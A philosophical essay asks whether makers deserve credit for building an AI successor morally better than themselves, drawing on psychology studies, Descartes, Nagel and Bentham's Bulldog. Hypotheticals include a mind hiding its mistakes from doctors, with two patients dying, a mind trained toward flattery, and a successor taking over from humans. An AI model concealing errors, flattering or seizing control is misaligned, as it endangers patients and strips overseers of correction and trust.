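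Suppose the robots start protecting sofas as carefully as babies. They may have discovered something about sofas that humans cannot grasp, or they may have gone badly wrong. Rini argues that people could not tell which, would almost certainly think the robots were getting worse, and would switch them off if they still could. Humans would therefore never let a machine become different enough to be much better than they are.

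Her argument is convincing about the sofas, but less so about improvements that people can follow, such as the laboratory's mind refusing to let the mayor's daughter jump the queue. A machine could also earn trust on harder questions through its record. If it had disagreed with people a hundred times, and they had decided after long reflection that it was right in ninety of those cases, they would have some reason to listen the next time. They would still need to be sure that it had not just worn them down, and success on questions that humans can eventually settle may not carry over to questions that they never could.

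The Organic view makes it harder even to say that a machine is better. If each kind of being has its own morality, a good robot and a good human may be no more comparable than a good knife and a good spoon. Engineers could avoid this problem by training robots to think and feel as much like humans as possible, but Rini thinks that would be cruel. Sooner or later a robot, which she calls the First Robot Existentialist, would ask why humans had made it that way, and the honest answer would be that it was useful and safe for humans.

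Rini proposes that humans treat robots as parents treat teenagers. Humans should argue with them and then accept even moral choices that no human finds acceptable, as long as the robots can give intelligible reasons and do not threaten obvious, immediate harm. A reason is intelligible if you can see that it might move somebody, even if it does not move you. This is a sensible way to live with a mind whose morality you cannot rank, but it does not show that the mind is better than you are, since plenty of bad people can give intelligible reasons for what they do.

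### What people think of AI moral judgements

Psychologists have begun to ask people to compare moral judgements by humans and machines. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues analysed answers from 286 American adults. Each read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair, and the other was the best the researchers could find among those written by 68 philosophy undergraduates.

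The participants did not know a machine was involved. On average they rated its answers as fairer and more trustworthy, and they thought the author was more virtuous and a better person, though not more compassionate. The preference was modest. On a scale where 10 meant choosing the machine's answer every time and 0 meant no preference, the median for overall quality was 1.4. At the end, they said on average that a computer was fairly unlikely ever to surpass a human in moral intelligence.

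Undergraduates are a fairly easy comparison, and most people can already see what is wrong with armed robbery. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, comparing advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but not significantly more nuanced.

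Some of those columns may have been in the model's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by giving GPT-4 twenty dilemmas that appeared after its release. They also showed it one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would match. Their 187 participants included business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who compared the two chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Panel members chose it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them compared the two, so the result could easily be chance.

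The researchers then divided 642 other people into three groups. In the group that had to choose an adviser before reading any advice, 72.6% preferred a human. The other two groups read both pieces of advice, and 53.2% preferred the human's in the group that saw labels, compared with 46.3% in the group that didn't. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar bias in experiments with 230 participants and older OpenAI models. In painful dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, people agreed more with the machines' answers than with human ones. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of the actual source.

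If anything, these results show that people rate answers lower once they know a machine wrote them, so they are not just flattering machines. But there are other reasons to distrust the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the machine's high ratings to its style. Participants may have preferred clear, well-organised prose to students' hurried answers.

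Most of these models are now more than two years old, but newer models do not always get higher ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters made over 1,200 evaluations of replies to people asking for help on Reddit with their well-being, not with moral questions. The experts preferred AI advice to human advice, but they rated GPT-4o slightly above its successor, GPT-5, on almost everything except sycophancy. Advice can apparently get high ratings even when less flattering advice is available.

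Machines also disagree with each other. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment in which researchers asked two OpenAI models for advice a thousand times on each of two dilemmas. GPT-4o advised diverting a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several, in 41.5% of its answers, while o1-mini did so in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man in front of it, GPT-4o never advised pushing him, while o1-mini did so in 40.1% of its answers. People might rate both models above a student, but at least one of them often gives bad advice.

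### Who marks the examiners?

If people cannot rely on ratings by the public, they might turn to moral philosophers. For a test called MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should contain, and AI answers were scored against these lists. Even the best models did surprisingly badly. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that flaws in the test explain much of this result.

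Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the lists. On a sample of 100 cases, lists by three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the items on the philosophers' lists broke the test's rule that items should be general. When they rewrote those items, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

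Zhu and Lazar may well be right, but their paper shows how hard it is to test a mind that might be better than its examiners. When a machine's answer differs from the philosophers' list, somebody has to decide whether the machine has missed something or the list is faulty. For part of their study, Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4, together with an automatic comparison of wording, to find good points that appeared only in the machines' lists or only in the philosophers'. Of the eleven models they tested, GPT-5.4 itself had the best ratio, with 741 points that only it had made and 167 that only the philosophers had made. It may have written the best lists, but because it was helping to grade its own work, we can't rely on this result to show that.

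Even a perfect list would only show that a machine can tell what matters in a case. Small, cheap models did nearly as well at this as the leading ones, so it may not be very difficult. Moral goodness also requires good motives and good actions, and these studies tested neither. An applicant for a care home job can write well about why it is wrong to hit residents, but his employer learns more from how he behaves when he is alone on a night shift and a resident spits at him.

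### Asking the successor

The makers could not prove that their successor is morally better by asking what it thinks of them. If it is morally better than any human, its opinion of them ought to count for more than their own. But they would need to know that it is better before they could give its opinion that extra weight.

Jean-Paul Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, speculates about what a sentient superintelligence would think of humanity. He suggests eight principles it might follow and says how confident he is in each, but admits he has no empirical evidence for any of them. He is highly confident that it would make finer moral distinctions than humans do and would therefore judge individuals separately from the group. He is also highly confident in "recurprocity", his term for the idea that the machine would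 treat humans well in the hope that its own successors will treat it well. He has little confidence that it would be morally better just because it was more conscious, or that it would favour humans because they made it.

He offers a sample scorecard of how much humanity has helped to bring such a mind about. Humanity gets its highest mark for financial investment, good marks for building computers and networks, and a poor mark for thinking about the moral issues. A machine might well be grateful for the money, but people who invested only to get rich would earn the same mark as people who invested for moral reasons. The scorecard measures how useful people were to the machine, but vindication depends on whether they were morally good.

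Van Belle also thinks people are already creating the conditions under which the machine will judge them. He recommends that developers include only as much hateful and violent material in its training data as it needs, partly because the internet makes people look worse than they are. He may be right about the internet, but humans would then be choosing what their judge reads about them. A fair verdict would require an accurate picture of humanity, including the faults that the internet does not exaggerate.

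Training makes this problem worse because developers adjust a model's answers partly by rewarding the ones people like, and people like being praised. Suppose training leads a mind to praise its makers 95 times in 100 whether they deserve it or not. Its praise is then no evidence that they deserve it. Now suppose the developers of another mind never rewarded any opinion of themselves, and it praises makers who deserve it 80 times in 100 and makers who don't 20 times in 100. Its praise is four times as likely if the makers are good, so someone who began 50% confident that they are good should become 80% confident.

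Blame from a mind trained to please its makers can be good evidence that they did wrong. Suppose such a mind praises 99 in 100 deserving makers and 90 in 100 undeserving ones, and blames the rest. Its praise is therefore weak evidence that they deserve it, but it blames undeserving makers ten times as often as deserving ones, so makers should take its criticism seriously.

It would be hard to build a mind with no trained opinion of its makers, since it would learn from books and articles in which humans both praise and condemn themselves. Its verdict might only repeat what it had read. People could make its approval more credible by no longer rewarding it for opinions about its developers, and by checking whether it criticises them when they have plainly done wrong. They could also ask it about rival companies, to see whether it just praises whoever built it.

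In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is much more optimistic about trusting machines. The essay claims that AIs are "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people" and argues that humans should eventually let them make most high-stakes decisions, but only after they pass several tests. There should be strong evidence that they are not hiding bad motives, for example because they behave well in important situations where they could get away with misbehaving. They should be willing to change their values for good reasons, and they should manage smaller things well, such as a company, before anyone gives them larger ones.

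Those tests look at conduct, so they are better evidence of goodness than ratings of written answers. The test of whether the AIs are good at moral philosophy is weaker. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans and, once people are satisfied that they are, asking the AIs which moral views are true. But the essay also predicts that the right moral view will look "bizarre and alien", so philosophers may mark down an AI that has found it, much as Rini expects people to switch off the robots that protect sofas. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. That would be foolish, but people know Carlsen is better because he wins, and moral philosophy has no such clear test.

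Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that governments could require AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan before handing over power. The aim is to stop any one company from seizing control, but requiring agreement could also help check an AI's opinion of its makers. If all three AIs thought well of the same engineers, at least two of them would not be praising their own makers. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from much the same books and websites, because their judgments would be less independent.

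A more useful verdict would contain details people could check. Suppose the laboratory's mind says that one engineer reported a dangerous fault after her manager told her to ignore it, and that two directors hid letters from borrowers who were about to lose their homes. The staff can look for the fault report and the letters. If they find them, they have good evidence about the engineer and the directors without needing to know that the mind is morally better than they are.

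## How much credit passes from a creation to its makers

Suppose the staff find the fault report and the hidden letters, and over the years everyone comes to accept that the laboratory's mind is morally better than any human. The engineers caused it to exist, but people cause many good things that are not to their credit, as a man may foil a robbery by accident when his car breaks down outside a bank.

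Two old ideas would settle whether the engineers deserve credit without any inquiry into how they worked. Descartes, in *Meditations III-IV*, held that a cause must contain at least as much reality, or perfection, as its effect, so that the more perfect "cannot come into being from what is less perfect". He used this principle to argue that God exists, since he had an idea of a perfect being and thought that his own imperfect mind could not have been its source. The other idea is that you can know a tree by its fruit. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus warns about false prophets and says that a bad tree cannot bear good fruit.

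If either idea holds for moral goodness, a good successor proves that its makers were good. But Descartes's principle would also make a morally superior successor impossible, because it requires makers to be at least as good as whatever they make.

Descartes was also ranking things by how much reality they have, which is different from how morally good they are. A kind engineer and a cruel one are both finite minds, so they rank equally. To apply his principle here, one would have to assume that goodness, like heat in his view, can only come from something at least as perfect.

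Descartes's critics, chiefly Marin Mersenne, raised a counterexample in the Second Objections (available in modern English from Early Modern Texts). They said that sun, rain and earth have no life, yet produce plants and flies. Descartes replied first that animals have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks, and second that if they do have one, sun, rain and earth cannot be their whole cause. The second reply would protect the principle from any counterexample, because one can always suppose a further cause, but it also makes the principle useless for judging engineers. If the mind they build is better than they are, a follower of Descartes will conclude that something else helped to make it, and the engineers may still be bad.

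Evolution is a harder case for both ideas. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates the origin of life to about 4 billion years ago and *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago. Nothing on Earth was kind or cruel when life began, and natural selection has no motives, yet it has produced people who give a kidney to a stranger. Descartes would presumably have said that God was the whole cause, but that would be no reason to give natural selection moral credit.

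Good children sometimes have bad parents. A violent man's daughter may become an unusually gentle nurse because she remembers being frightened. Her father helped cause her gentleness but deserves no praise for it. By contrast, a village piano teacher deserves some credit if her pupil becomes a successful concert pianist, even though she could never have played as well as he does. She noticed his talent, made him practise his scales and sent him to a better teacher when she had nothing left to teach him.

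The saying about fruit is more useful than Descartes's principle if we read it as advice about evidence. We can judge a tree by many years of fruit, and a teacher whose pupils keep turning out well is probably a good teacher. The laboratory has made only one mind, which is weaker evidence about its makers, because even a neglected tree can produce one good apple.

### What earns credit

It is easier to deserve blame than praise. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that people can deserve blame for a bad result if they were merely reckless or negligent, but deserve credit for a good one only if they put in effort, showed talent or made some sacrifice. A student who has a chatbot write her essay earns little credit if it is good, but is still to blame if it libels someone.

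Whether a maker deserves credit seems to depend on five things. The first is causal contribution. A director who joined the company after the launch contributed nothing to the mind's goodness. The second is control, which the rival firm with the stolen design and the mistyped setting lacked.

A maker can foresee a result without intending it, and both foresight and intention affect how much credit she deserves. Suppose an engineer trains the mind on hospital conversations to make it better at billing, and it unexpectedly becomes compassionate. She can hardly take credit for that. If she had expected the compassion but cared only about the billing contract, she would deserve a little more credit, because she knew what she was bringing about. She would deserve much more if the compassion had been her aim.

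The last factor is how much the maker sacrificed or risked. An investor who put in money he would never miss deserves less moral credit than an engineer who risked her job by reporting a dangerous fault.

Only the causal contribution is necessary, since nobody earns credit for a result they had no part in. The other four factors raise or lower the credit, and how much the work demanded of the makers probably matters least. An engineer who solves the hardest problem easily still deserves credit for her talent. People seem to weigh similar factors when they judge creative work. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people decided who owned a work made with AI by considering originality, effort and control.

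### Credit for a mind that learns

Programmers can usually explain what each line of code they write is for. Engineers don't write a trained mind's honesty line by line. They choose examples and reward some answers more than others, and the training process adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the mind gives the better-rewarded kinds of answer more often. Afterwards the engineers may be unable to find the settings that make it honest.

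Engineers have roughly as much control over an artificial mind's character as a breeder has over her dogs' temperament. A breeder cannot design a gentle temperament, but she decides which dogs to mate and which puppies to keep, and she deserves credit if her dogs are gentle for thirty years. Engineers can also test several minds and release only the best. Even if luck made one of fifty minds kinder than the rest, the engineers can take credit for choosing it, provided they could tell real kindness from a good imitation.

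The engineers' foresight is less complete. They may have expected the mind to be honest with patients. Suppose it also starts writing, unasked, to the families of people who died alone. If the engineers aimed at kindness in general, they can still take some credit for these unplanned letters. A father who teaches his son to notice lonely people can likewise be proud when the boy visits a neighbour the father has never met.

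But the engineers deserve less credit the more the mind's goodness is its own achievement. Suppose they rewarded it for deferring to officials, and it came to see for itself that the mayor's daughter should wait her turn like everyone else. If it then refused the mayor, the engineers could not take credit for the refusal, because it went against their training. If they had instead fixed every response in advance, they would deserve nearly all the credit, but it would be doubtful whether the mind was good at all, since it would only be carrying out their decisions.

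Giving one person more credit need not leave less for others. When a pianist plays superbly, his teacher deserves credit for giving him a technique, and he deserves credit for what he does with it. Likewise, the engineers could deserve praise for making a mind that can reason well and cares about the answer, and the mind could deserve praise for its conclusions.

This is a good reply, but it gives the makers the least credit for the qualities that are most important to a claim of vindication. That claim depends on the mind being better than its makers, and they are least likely to have deliberately given it qualities they lack themselves.

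This is less of a problem if the mind only lives up to ordinary human standards more reliably than people do. Its makers could have aimed at that, since people can build things more reliable than themselves. But if its standards are better than any human's, its makers could at most have hoped for them and left room for them to develop.

### Experiments on credit and blame

Psychologists have tested whether using AI reduces the credit people get. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each read a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI or had typed short prompts into a language model, either a standard one such as ChatGPT or a personalised one further trained on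 Robin's earlier writing. The post either helped many people or harmed them with disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

When the post was helpful, Robin got less credit for using the standard model than for writing it unaided: 18.5 points less in the United Kingdom, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore. Robin got between 14 and 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one in every country except China, where the difference was about 5 points and could have been chance. Robin did not get significantly less credit for using the personalised model than for writing without AI in any of the three countries with usable data.

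Blame followed a different pattern. Blame for a harmful post did not clearly depend on which model Robin used, apart from a small effect in China that disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for a post written with either model than for one written unaided.

Robin was using a model, not building one, so the results apply to engineers only by analogy. Robin gave both models the same kind of short prompt and took no more care over the post when using the personalised one, so participants were apparently giving credit for the earlier work that had gone into that model. By the same reasoning, engineers who taught a mind to be honest through their own patient conversations deserve more credit than engineers who trained it on examples of honesty from strangers.

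People may also give some of the credit to the machine. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) describes a study of drivers with AI assistants. When an assistant played an active part, participants held it more responsible for avoiding an accident than for causing one, but they did not show this difference when judging the human driver. Longin, one of the researchers, speculated that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it.

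*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants still held developers causally responsible for harm when the AI had played the leading part. They judged a developer who had ignored evaluation results for profit much like one who had never run any evaluations. Seeing a mind in the AI may change how people assign responsibility. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found across three studies that people blamed an AI more when they thought it had a humanlike mind. If praise follows the same pattern, a successor that strikes everyone as a person will get much of the praise itself.

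These studies can't establish who deserves credit, since a majority can be unfair. But the difference between praise and blame is easy to defend. It means that a careless company deserves blame if its successor turns out cruel, but very little praise if the successor turns out kind.

### Two careful laboratories

Suppose two laboratories take exactly the same care. They run the same tests, postpone their launches for the same reasons and employ equally decent people. Because training is partly random, one laboratory produces a morally excellent mind. The other's mind seems just as good until its third year, when it begins hiding its mistakes from doctors, and two patients die.

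Immanuel Kant would have judged the two teams alike. He thought that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and would still "sparkle like a jewel". Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, pointed out that people do not judge one another this way. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself slightly if nothing happens, but if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he cannot control whether a child runs out. Nagel calls it *moral luck* when people judge someone for what he does even though an important part of it depends on things outside his control.

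Nagel noticed that, in such cases, people seem to assign blame roughly by multiplying how bad someone's state of mind was by how bad the outcome was. If praise works the same way, this explains why the thieves with the mistyped setting deserve no praise, since they had no good intentions to multiply by the goodness of the mind they made.

Decisions under uncertainty are more troubling, because the outcome can determine whether people deserve praise or blame. Nagel's examples include the Decembrists, who persuaded troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825. They would be heroes if they had won, but they lost and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments the troops suffered. Anyone who launches a successor takes a similar gamble, knowing beforehand that they will have done something magnificent if it goes well and something dreadful if it goes badly.

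Nagel set a limit to this, holding that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can justify them. Suppose both laboratories had known there was a one in ten chance that their minds would turn on patients, and had launched them anyway. The luckier team would have good reason to feel relieved, but its decision would have been just as bad as the other team's.

Nagel doesn't resolve the conflict between Kant's view and ordinary judgement, but claims of vindication don't require a resolution. If vindication means evidence of worth, luck should make no difference between the two teams, because anyone who already knows that they took equal care can learn nothing more about their characters from the results. If vindication means an addition to worth, luck does affect their records. One team has given the world something good and the other is responsible for two deaths, though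 it would still be odd to call the first team better people.

### How strong is the evidence?

Outsiders seldom know how careful a laboratory was, so they have to learn what they can from the result. How much they learn depends on how often bad makers would also have succeeded. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose 1,000 companies try to build a good successor, 300 with good makers and 700 with bad ones. If good makers succeed 40% of the time and bad makers 10% of the time, 120 companies with good makers and 70 with bad makers will succeed. Since 120 of the 190 successful companies have good makers, someone who began 30% confident that a company's makers were good should become about 63% confident on learning that it succeeded.

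Now suppose that bad makers succeed 35% of the time. The number of successful companies with bad makers rises to 245, so only 120 of the 365 successful companies, or about 33%, have good makers. The outsider now learns almost nothing from a company's success, because bad makers succeed more often while good makers succeed as often as before.

| | Bad makers succeed 10% of the time | Bad makers succeed 35% of the time |
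|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the makers are good, before the result | 30% | 30% |
| After a success | about 63% | about 33% |
| After a failure | about 22% | about 28% |

The important question is therefore how much success depends on the makers' character. Bad makers will rarely build a good mind if doing so takes people who will admit mistakes and delay a profitable launch, but they will often succeed if it mostly takes money and a large collection of other people's writing. Customers may also prefer a kind machine, which would give greedy makers a reason to build one.

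The evidence about the makers' character also gets weaker as the method spreads. The first team to build a good successor may need unusual integrity, because nobody knows yet what works. Once that team has published its method, dishonest people can follow it, so the tenth good successor could be just as good as the first but much weaker evidence of its makers' character.

Failure is also weak evidence about the makers, because most good makers fail too. Even when bad makers rarely succeed, a failure only lowers confidence that a company is good from 30% to about 22%.

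### Can humanity take the credit?

In April 2025, Elon Musk wrote that humanity increasingly appears to be a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main program. Arena's *The Silicon Man* treats this idea as hopeful and argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. Developers train AI models on trillions of words and word fragments written by people, from novels and textbooks to Reddit threads. According to the essay, a superintelligence made this way would combine nearly everything people have recorded and carry small traces of almost everyone who has ever posted on the internet.

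The essay is about purpose, not merit. It compares humanity's purpose to that of a finch's curved beak, which is to crack nuts, and nobody gives a beak moral credit for cracking nuts. But the point about training data does let most people claim a causal contribution that they otherwise could not.

One contributor might be a woman who spent her evenings in 2009 answering strangers' questions about bereavement on a web forum, and whose answers helped make the laboratory's mind gentle. She had no control over the mind, did not foresee it and was not trying to build it, so by the ordinary conditions for credit she deserves almost none for it. She does deserve credit for her kindness to the strangers, but she had already earned that when she answered them.

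Even a complete record of whose words shaped the mind would not settle how to divide the credit. A cruel letter might have taught the mind more about suffering than a kind one did, but its writer would deserve no credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues similarly that when people work with AI, tracing who contributed what cannot determine whether someone should get less professional credit, because that depends on the obligations and norms of the setting.

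Humanity's best claim to credit is that the successor is evidence of human worth. If engineers could make a mind good just by training it on what ordinary people wrote, there must have been a lot of goodness in the writing. The claim is weaker if the engineers first had to remove a great deal of hatred from the writing, or reward the mind for years before it stopped imitating the hatred that remained. In that case, the mind's goodness is better evidence about the people who chose what to remove and what to reward.

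People also take pride in things that others did on their behalf. Many Americans felt they had a share in the Moon landing, with some justification, because their taxes paid for the rockets and their representatives voted for the programme. A private company that builds a successor has no such mandate. If most people would rather not have a successor, the company cannot claim to act for humanity, and the people who tried to stop it can hardly take credit for its success.

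Polls could show whether people want a successor, provided pollsters asked about that directly. Someone who worries that AI will take her job may have no opinion about whether it should take humanity's place. But even an overwhelming majority in favour would not earn humanity much credit, because approving of something takes no effort or sacrifice. If nine people in ten wanted the laboratory to succeed but did nothing to help, they would deserve about as much credit for the mind as football supporters deserve for a goal they watched on television. They would deserve much more if they had voted for higher taxes to pay for ten years of safety tests, knowing what the tests were for, because they would then have contributed, had some control, meant well and borne a real cost.

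Even then, the credit would belong to the people who voted and paid. Those who voted against the tax would have a smaller share, although they paid it too. People who died in 1700 would have no credit for the vote, but it would be just as unfair to think less of them, because they never had the chance to take part.

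## Does the power to build a better mind show that its builders were good enough already?

Suppose people voted for the safety tax, waited ten years, and then handed their courts and ministries to a mind that was morally better than they were. It would be strange to keep saying that they cannot put anyone else first. Yet they may have handed over control because they believed this about themselves.

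An argument is *self-referential* if creating the successor, or judging it to be better, bears on the premises about its makers. A premise that was true when the makers started may be false by the time they finish, so it helps to number the steps.

### The charge of self-defeat

Some people might hold both that humans should give way to a better mind because they are morally limited and that giving way would be to their credit. The argument below against holding both views is a reconstruction, not the work of any particular author. In it, "the makers" means humanity as a whole.

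1. Humans should give way to a better successor because they cannot rise above their preference for themselves, their families and their own kind.
2. Anyone who builds a morally better being and yields to it for moral reasons has risen above that preference.
3. So if humans build and yield for moral reasons, the first premise is false, and they no longer have that reason to give way.
4. If they build and yield for other reasons, such as profit or boredom, the first premise may be true, but the act does not vindicate them.
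5. So humans cannot both need replacing on this ground and earn vindication by arranging it.

If a king abdicated because he thought he was too fond of power to be trusted with it, his council might beg him to stay, since only an unselfish man would do such a thing. But if he agreed to stay, they would have reason to doubt him again. Humans who built a successor and then decided that they were good enough to stay would be in the same position. However, the king could return from exile if leaving was a mistake, while humans could not return from extinction.

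The argument does not undermine Shiller's case for replacement, which does not depend on human failings. Someone could also accept that humans need replacing but give up the claim that creating their replacements would reflect well on them.

Dietrich does not quite hold the first premise either. He grants that evolution wired humans to be moral as well as immoral, and that their big brains let some of them see how to extend their morality. He doubts only that humans can improve significantly on their present level. There could be a limit on how well people usually behave even if they once did much better. But a stricter limit makes it harder to see how humans could bring themselves to leave, while a looser one gives them less reason to.

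Yielding power to a better mind would be stronger evidence of its builders' goodness than building it, because a greedy company could build a superb mind but would hardly give up its power to that mind afterwards. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), gives a reason to doubt that a morally better mind would spare humans this choice by taking over. He imagines that people intercept an alien fleet's messages and learn that it plans to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably have hopes and dreams, but Alexander would still want humans to fight them off, because aliens who would do this are "not as superior to us as they think". He sees no more prejudice in this than in a Native American's wish that English colonists not wipe out her people.

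If Alexander is right, a successor's claim to superiority can also be self-defeating. A mind that removed humans by force would lack the goodness that best justified its taking their place. It would have to ask them to step aside, and they would have to answer for good reasons or bad ones, so defenders of replacement cannot escape the dilemma by leaving the handover to the machine.

### Can humans be both unfit and admirable?

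A defender might reply that one fine act does not make a good species. A landlord who cheats his tenants every month may still run into a burning house to save a stranger's child, but the rescue gives his tenants little reason to expect fairer treatment. Dietrich's complaints are mostly about routine wrongs like the landlord's. His list includes lying, stealing and ruining other people's careers, which he chose because they are statistically common. He sets aside Hitler and Pol Pot as people whom science cannot yet explain. Yielding to a successor would not make up for any of these ordinary wrongs, and people might go on committing them until they left.

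This reply works better for yielding, which might take one afternoon's vote, than for building. The laboratory's engineers spent ten years admitting mistakes and postponing launches. It would be a stretch to call a decade of such behavior by thousands of people a brief lapse from their usual selfishness. They might still bully their children at home, so their decade would mainly show how people behave in well-run institutions. But that would be encouraging, because people can set up more of them. Dietrich invites anyone who still hopes to improve humans through teaching to try, though he expects the teaching to fail or to require draconian measures. A laboratory full of honest engineers would suggest that he gave up too soon.

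The reply also makes vindication harder, because if the fine act is an exception, it is poor evidence of what humans are generally like. The act can still improve their record, just as the landlord deserves credit for his brave act whatever his tenants think of him.

Perhaps only a few people rise above self-preference. A few hundred engineers might build the mind and welcome its rule while billions of others kept their self-preference. The first premise would then be true of nearly everyone. But those billions would also have to yield to the mind. If they did so willingly and for moral reasons, they would be as good as the engineers in the respect that matters, and there would be no reason to replace them. If they refused, somebody would have to force them, and people deserve no moral credit for yielding when they have no choice.

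Persson and Savulescu faced a similar difficulty over moral enhancement. Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* quotes their view that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, like fluoride in the water, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. If enhancement were voluntary, some people would refuse it, and the essay compares living with even a slight remaining risk of catastrophe to playing Russian roulette. Compulsion might solve the safety problem, but humanity would deserve little praise if a few idealists had manoeuvred it into retirement, just as a town doesn't show self-discipline when its council adds fluoride to the water.

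The engineers also count against the claim that humans have a moral limit, since they have the same evolutionary history as everyone else. They do not prove that everyone could do what they did, just as a few fast runners do not prove that everyone can run a four-minute mile. But anyone who wants to retire the whole species because of what it cannot do needs to explain why other people could not learn what the engineers learned.

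The best reply is that people can bind themselves to a standard they cannot keep day by day. A gambler who cannot walk past a casino without going in may still, when calm, sign a form that bars him from every casino in the country. He still needs the ban, but he deserves some credit because he signed the form for a good reason. Similarly, people might be too selfish on most days to treat others as they should, yet decent enough in their better moments to build something that would make up for it.

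This reply succeeds because step 3 infers a lasting ability from one good decision, which is too little evidence. The reply also fits Dietrich's view of human nature. He thinks other animals share the human preferences for kin, group and mating, but that only humans know that some ways of satisfying them are wrong. A creature that knows it is doing wrong and often cannot stop has good reason to bind itself.

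But the gambler only needs somebody to stop him at the casino door, and he does not have to leave the country. If humans are weak in the same way, their weakness gives them a reason to build a mind that will restrain them, but not to die out once it does. So the reply preserves vindication and the case for a better mind, but not the case for human extinction.

Self-binding is also harder when the thing that binds you is better than you are. The gambler knows what his form will do. Bentham's Bulldog would hand power to AIs whose values shift as they reflect on moral arguments, and considers this much better than locking in people's current values. Agreeing to that is more like promising to accept the ruling of an arbitrator who is still making up her mind about the law. It would take more humility or more recklessness than the gambler needed, and an outsider might find it hard to tell which.

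### Measuring makers by what they make

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall ends *Ethics for Machines*, an essay from about 2000, by predicting that machines will be better than humans and that "we will be better for having created them". He thinks moral codes evolved much as species did. They make people act against their apparent self-interest, but they spread because the societies that obeyed them tended to prosper. Hall worries that corporations are growing more powerful without the ability to learn such rules, and he thinks it would be plainly stupid to build superhuman machines that also lacked that ability.

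Hall concludes that if people can build machines morally better than themselves, they have a duty to do so. He argues that these machines would value everything people care about, from the arts to the biosphere, more than people do, and would look after it better. He expects people to go on living among the machines, so the duty he describes does not require people to leave.

He does not argue separately for his remark that "we will be better". It could mean that people will be better off, since he thinks a society with such machines would be better to live in, or that they will be better people. The second reading is a modest version of the addition claim, because doing one's duty normally improves one's record.

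A stronger claim is that a maker's worth depends directly on the worth of what she makes. It can be put as a formula, which is also a reconstruction:

W(maker) = c + a × W(successor)

Here *c* is the worth of the maker's own conduct, and *a* is her share of the credit, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). W has to stand for merit. If it stood for moral status, *a* would always be 0, because the theories Schwitzgebel surveys base a being's status on its own capacities, and building a mind with a certain capacity doesn't give the maker that capacity.

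Suppose one engineer built the laboratory's mind alone. Her conduct is worth 2 and the mind is worth 10. If she gets half the credit for the mind, her worth is 2 + 5 = 7, and the mind is still better than she is. If she gets nine tenths of the credit, her worth is 2 + 9 = 11. She is then better than the mind, so she has not built a mind superior to herself, which is what earned her the credit.

The successor is worthier than its maker only if W(successor) > c + a × W(successor), which simplifies to W(successor) > c ÷ (1 − a). The table uses c = 2.

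| Share of credit (a) | Maker's worth if the successor is worth 10 | Successor is worthier only if its worth exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | no number is high enough |

The last row holds for any maker who is not a bad person on balance:

1. A maker's worth is the worth of her own conduct plus her credit for what she makes.
2. She gets all the credit for the successor's worth.
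3. Her own conduct is not bad on balance, so c is zero or more.
4. So her worth is at least as great as the successor's.
5. So nobody whose conduct meets this condition can create a being worthier than herself.

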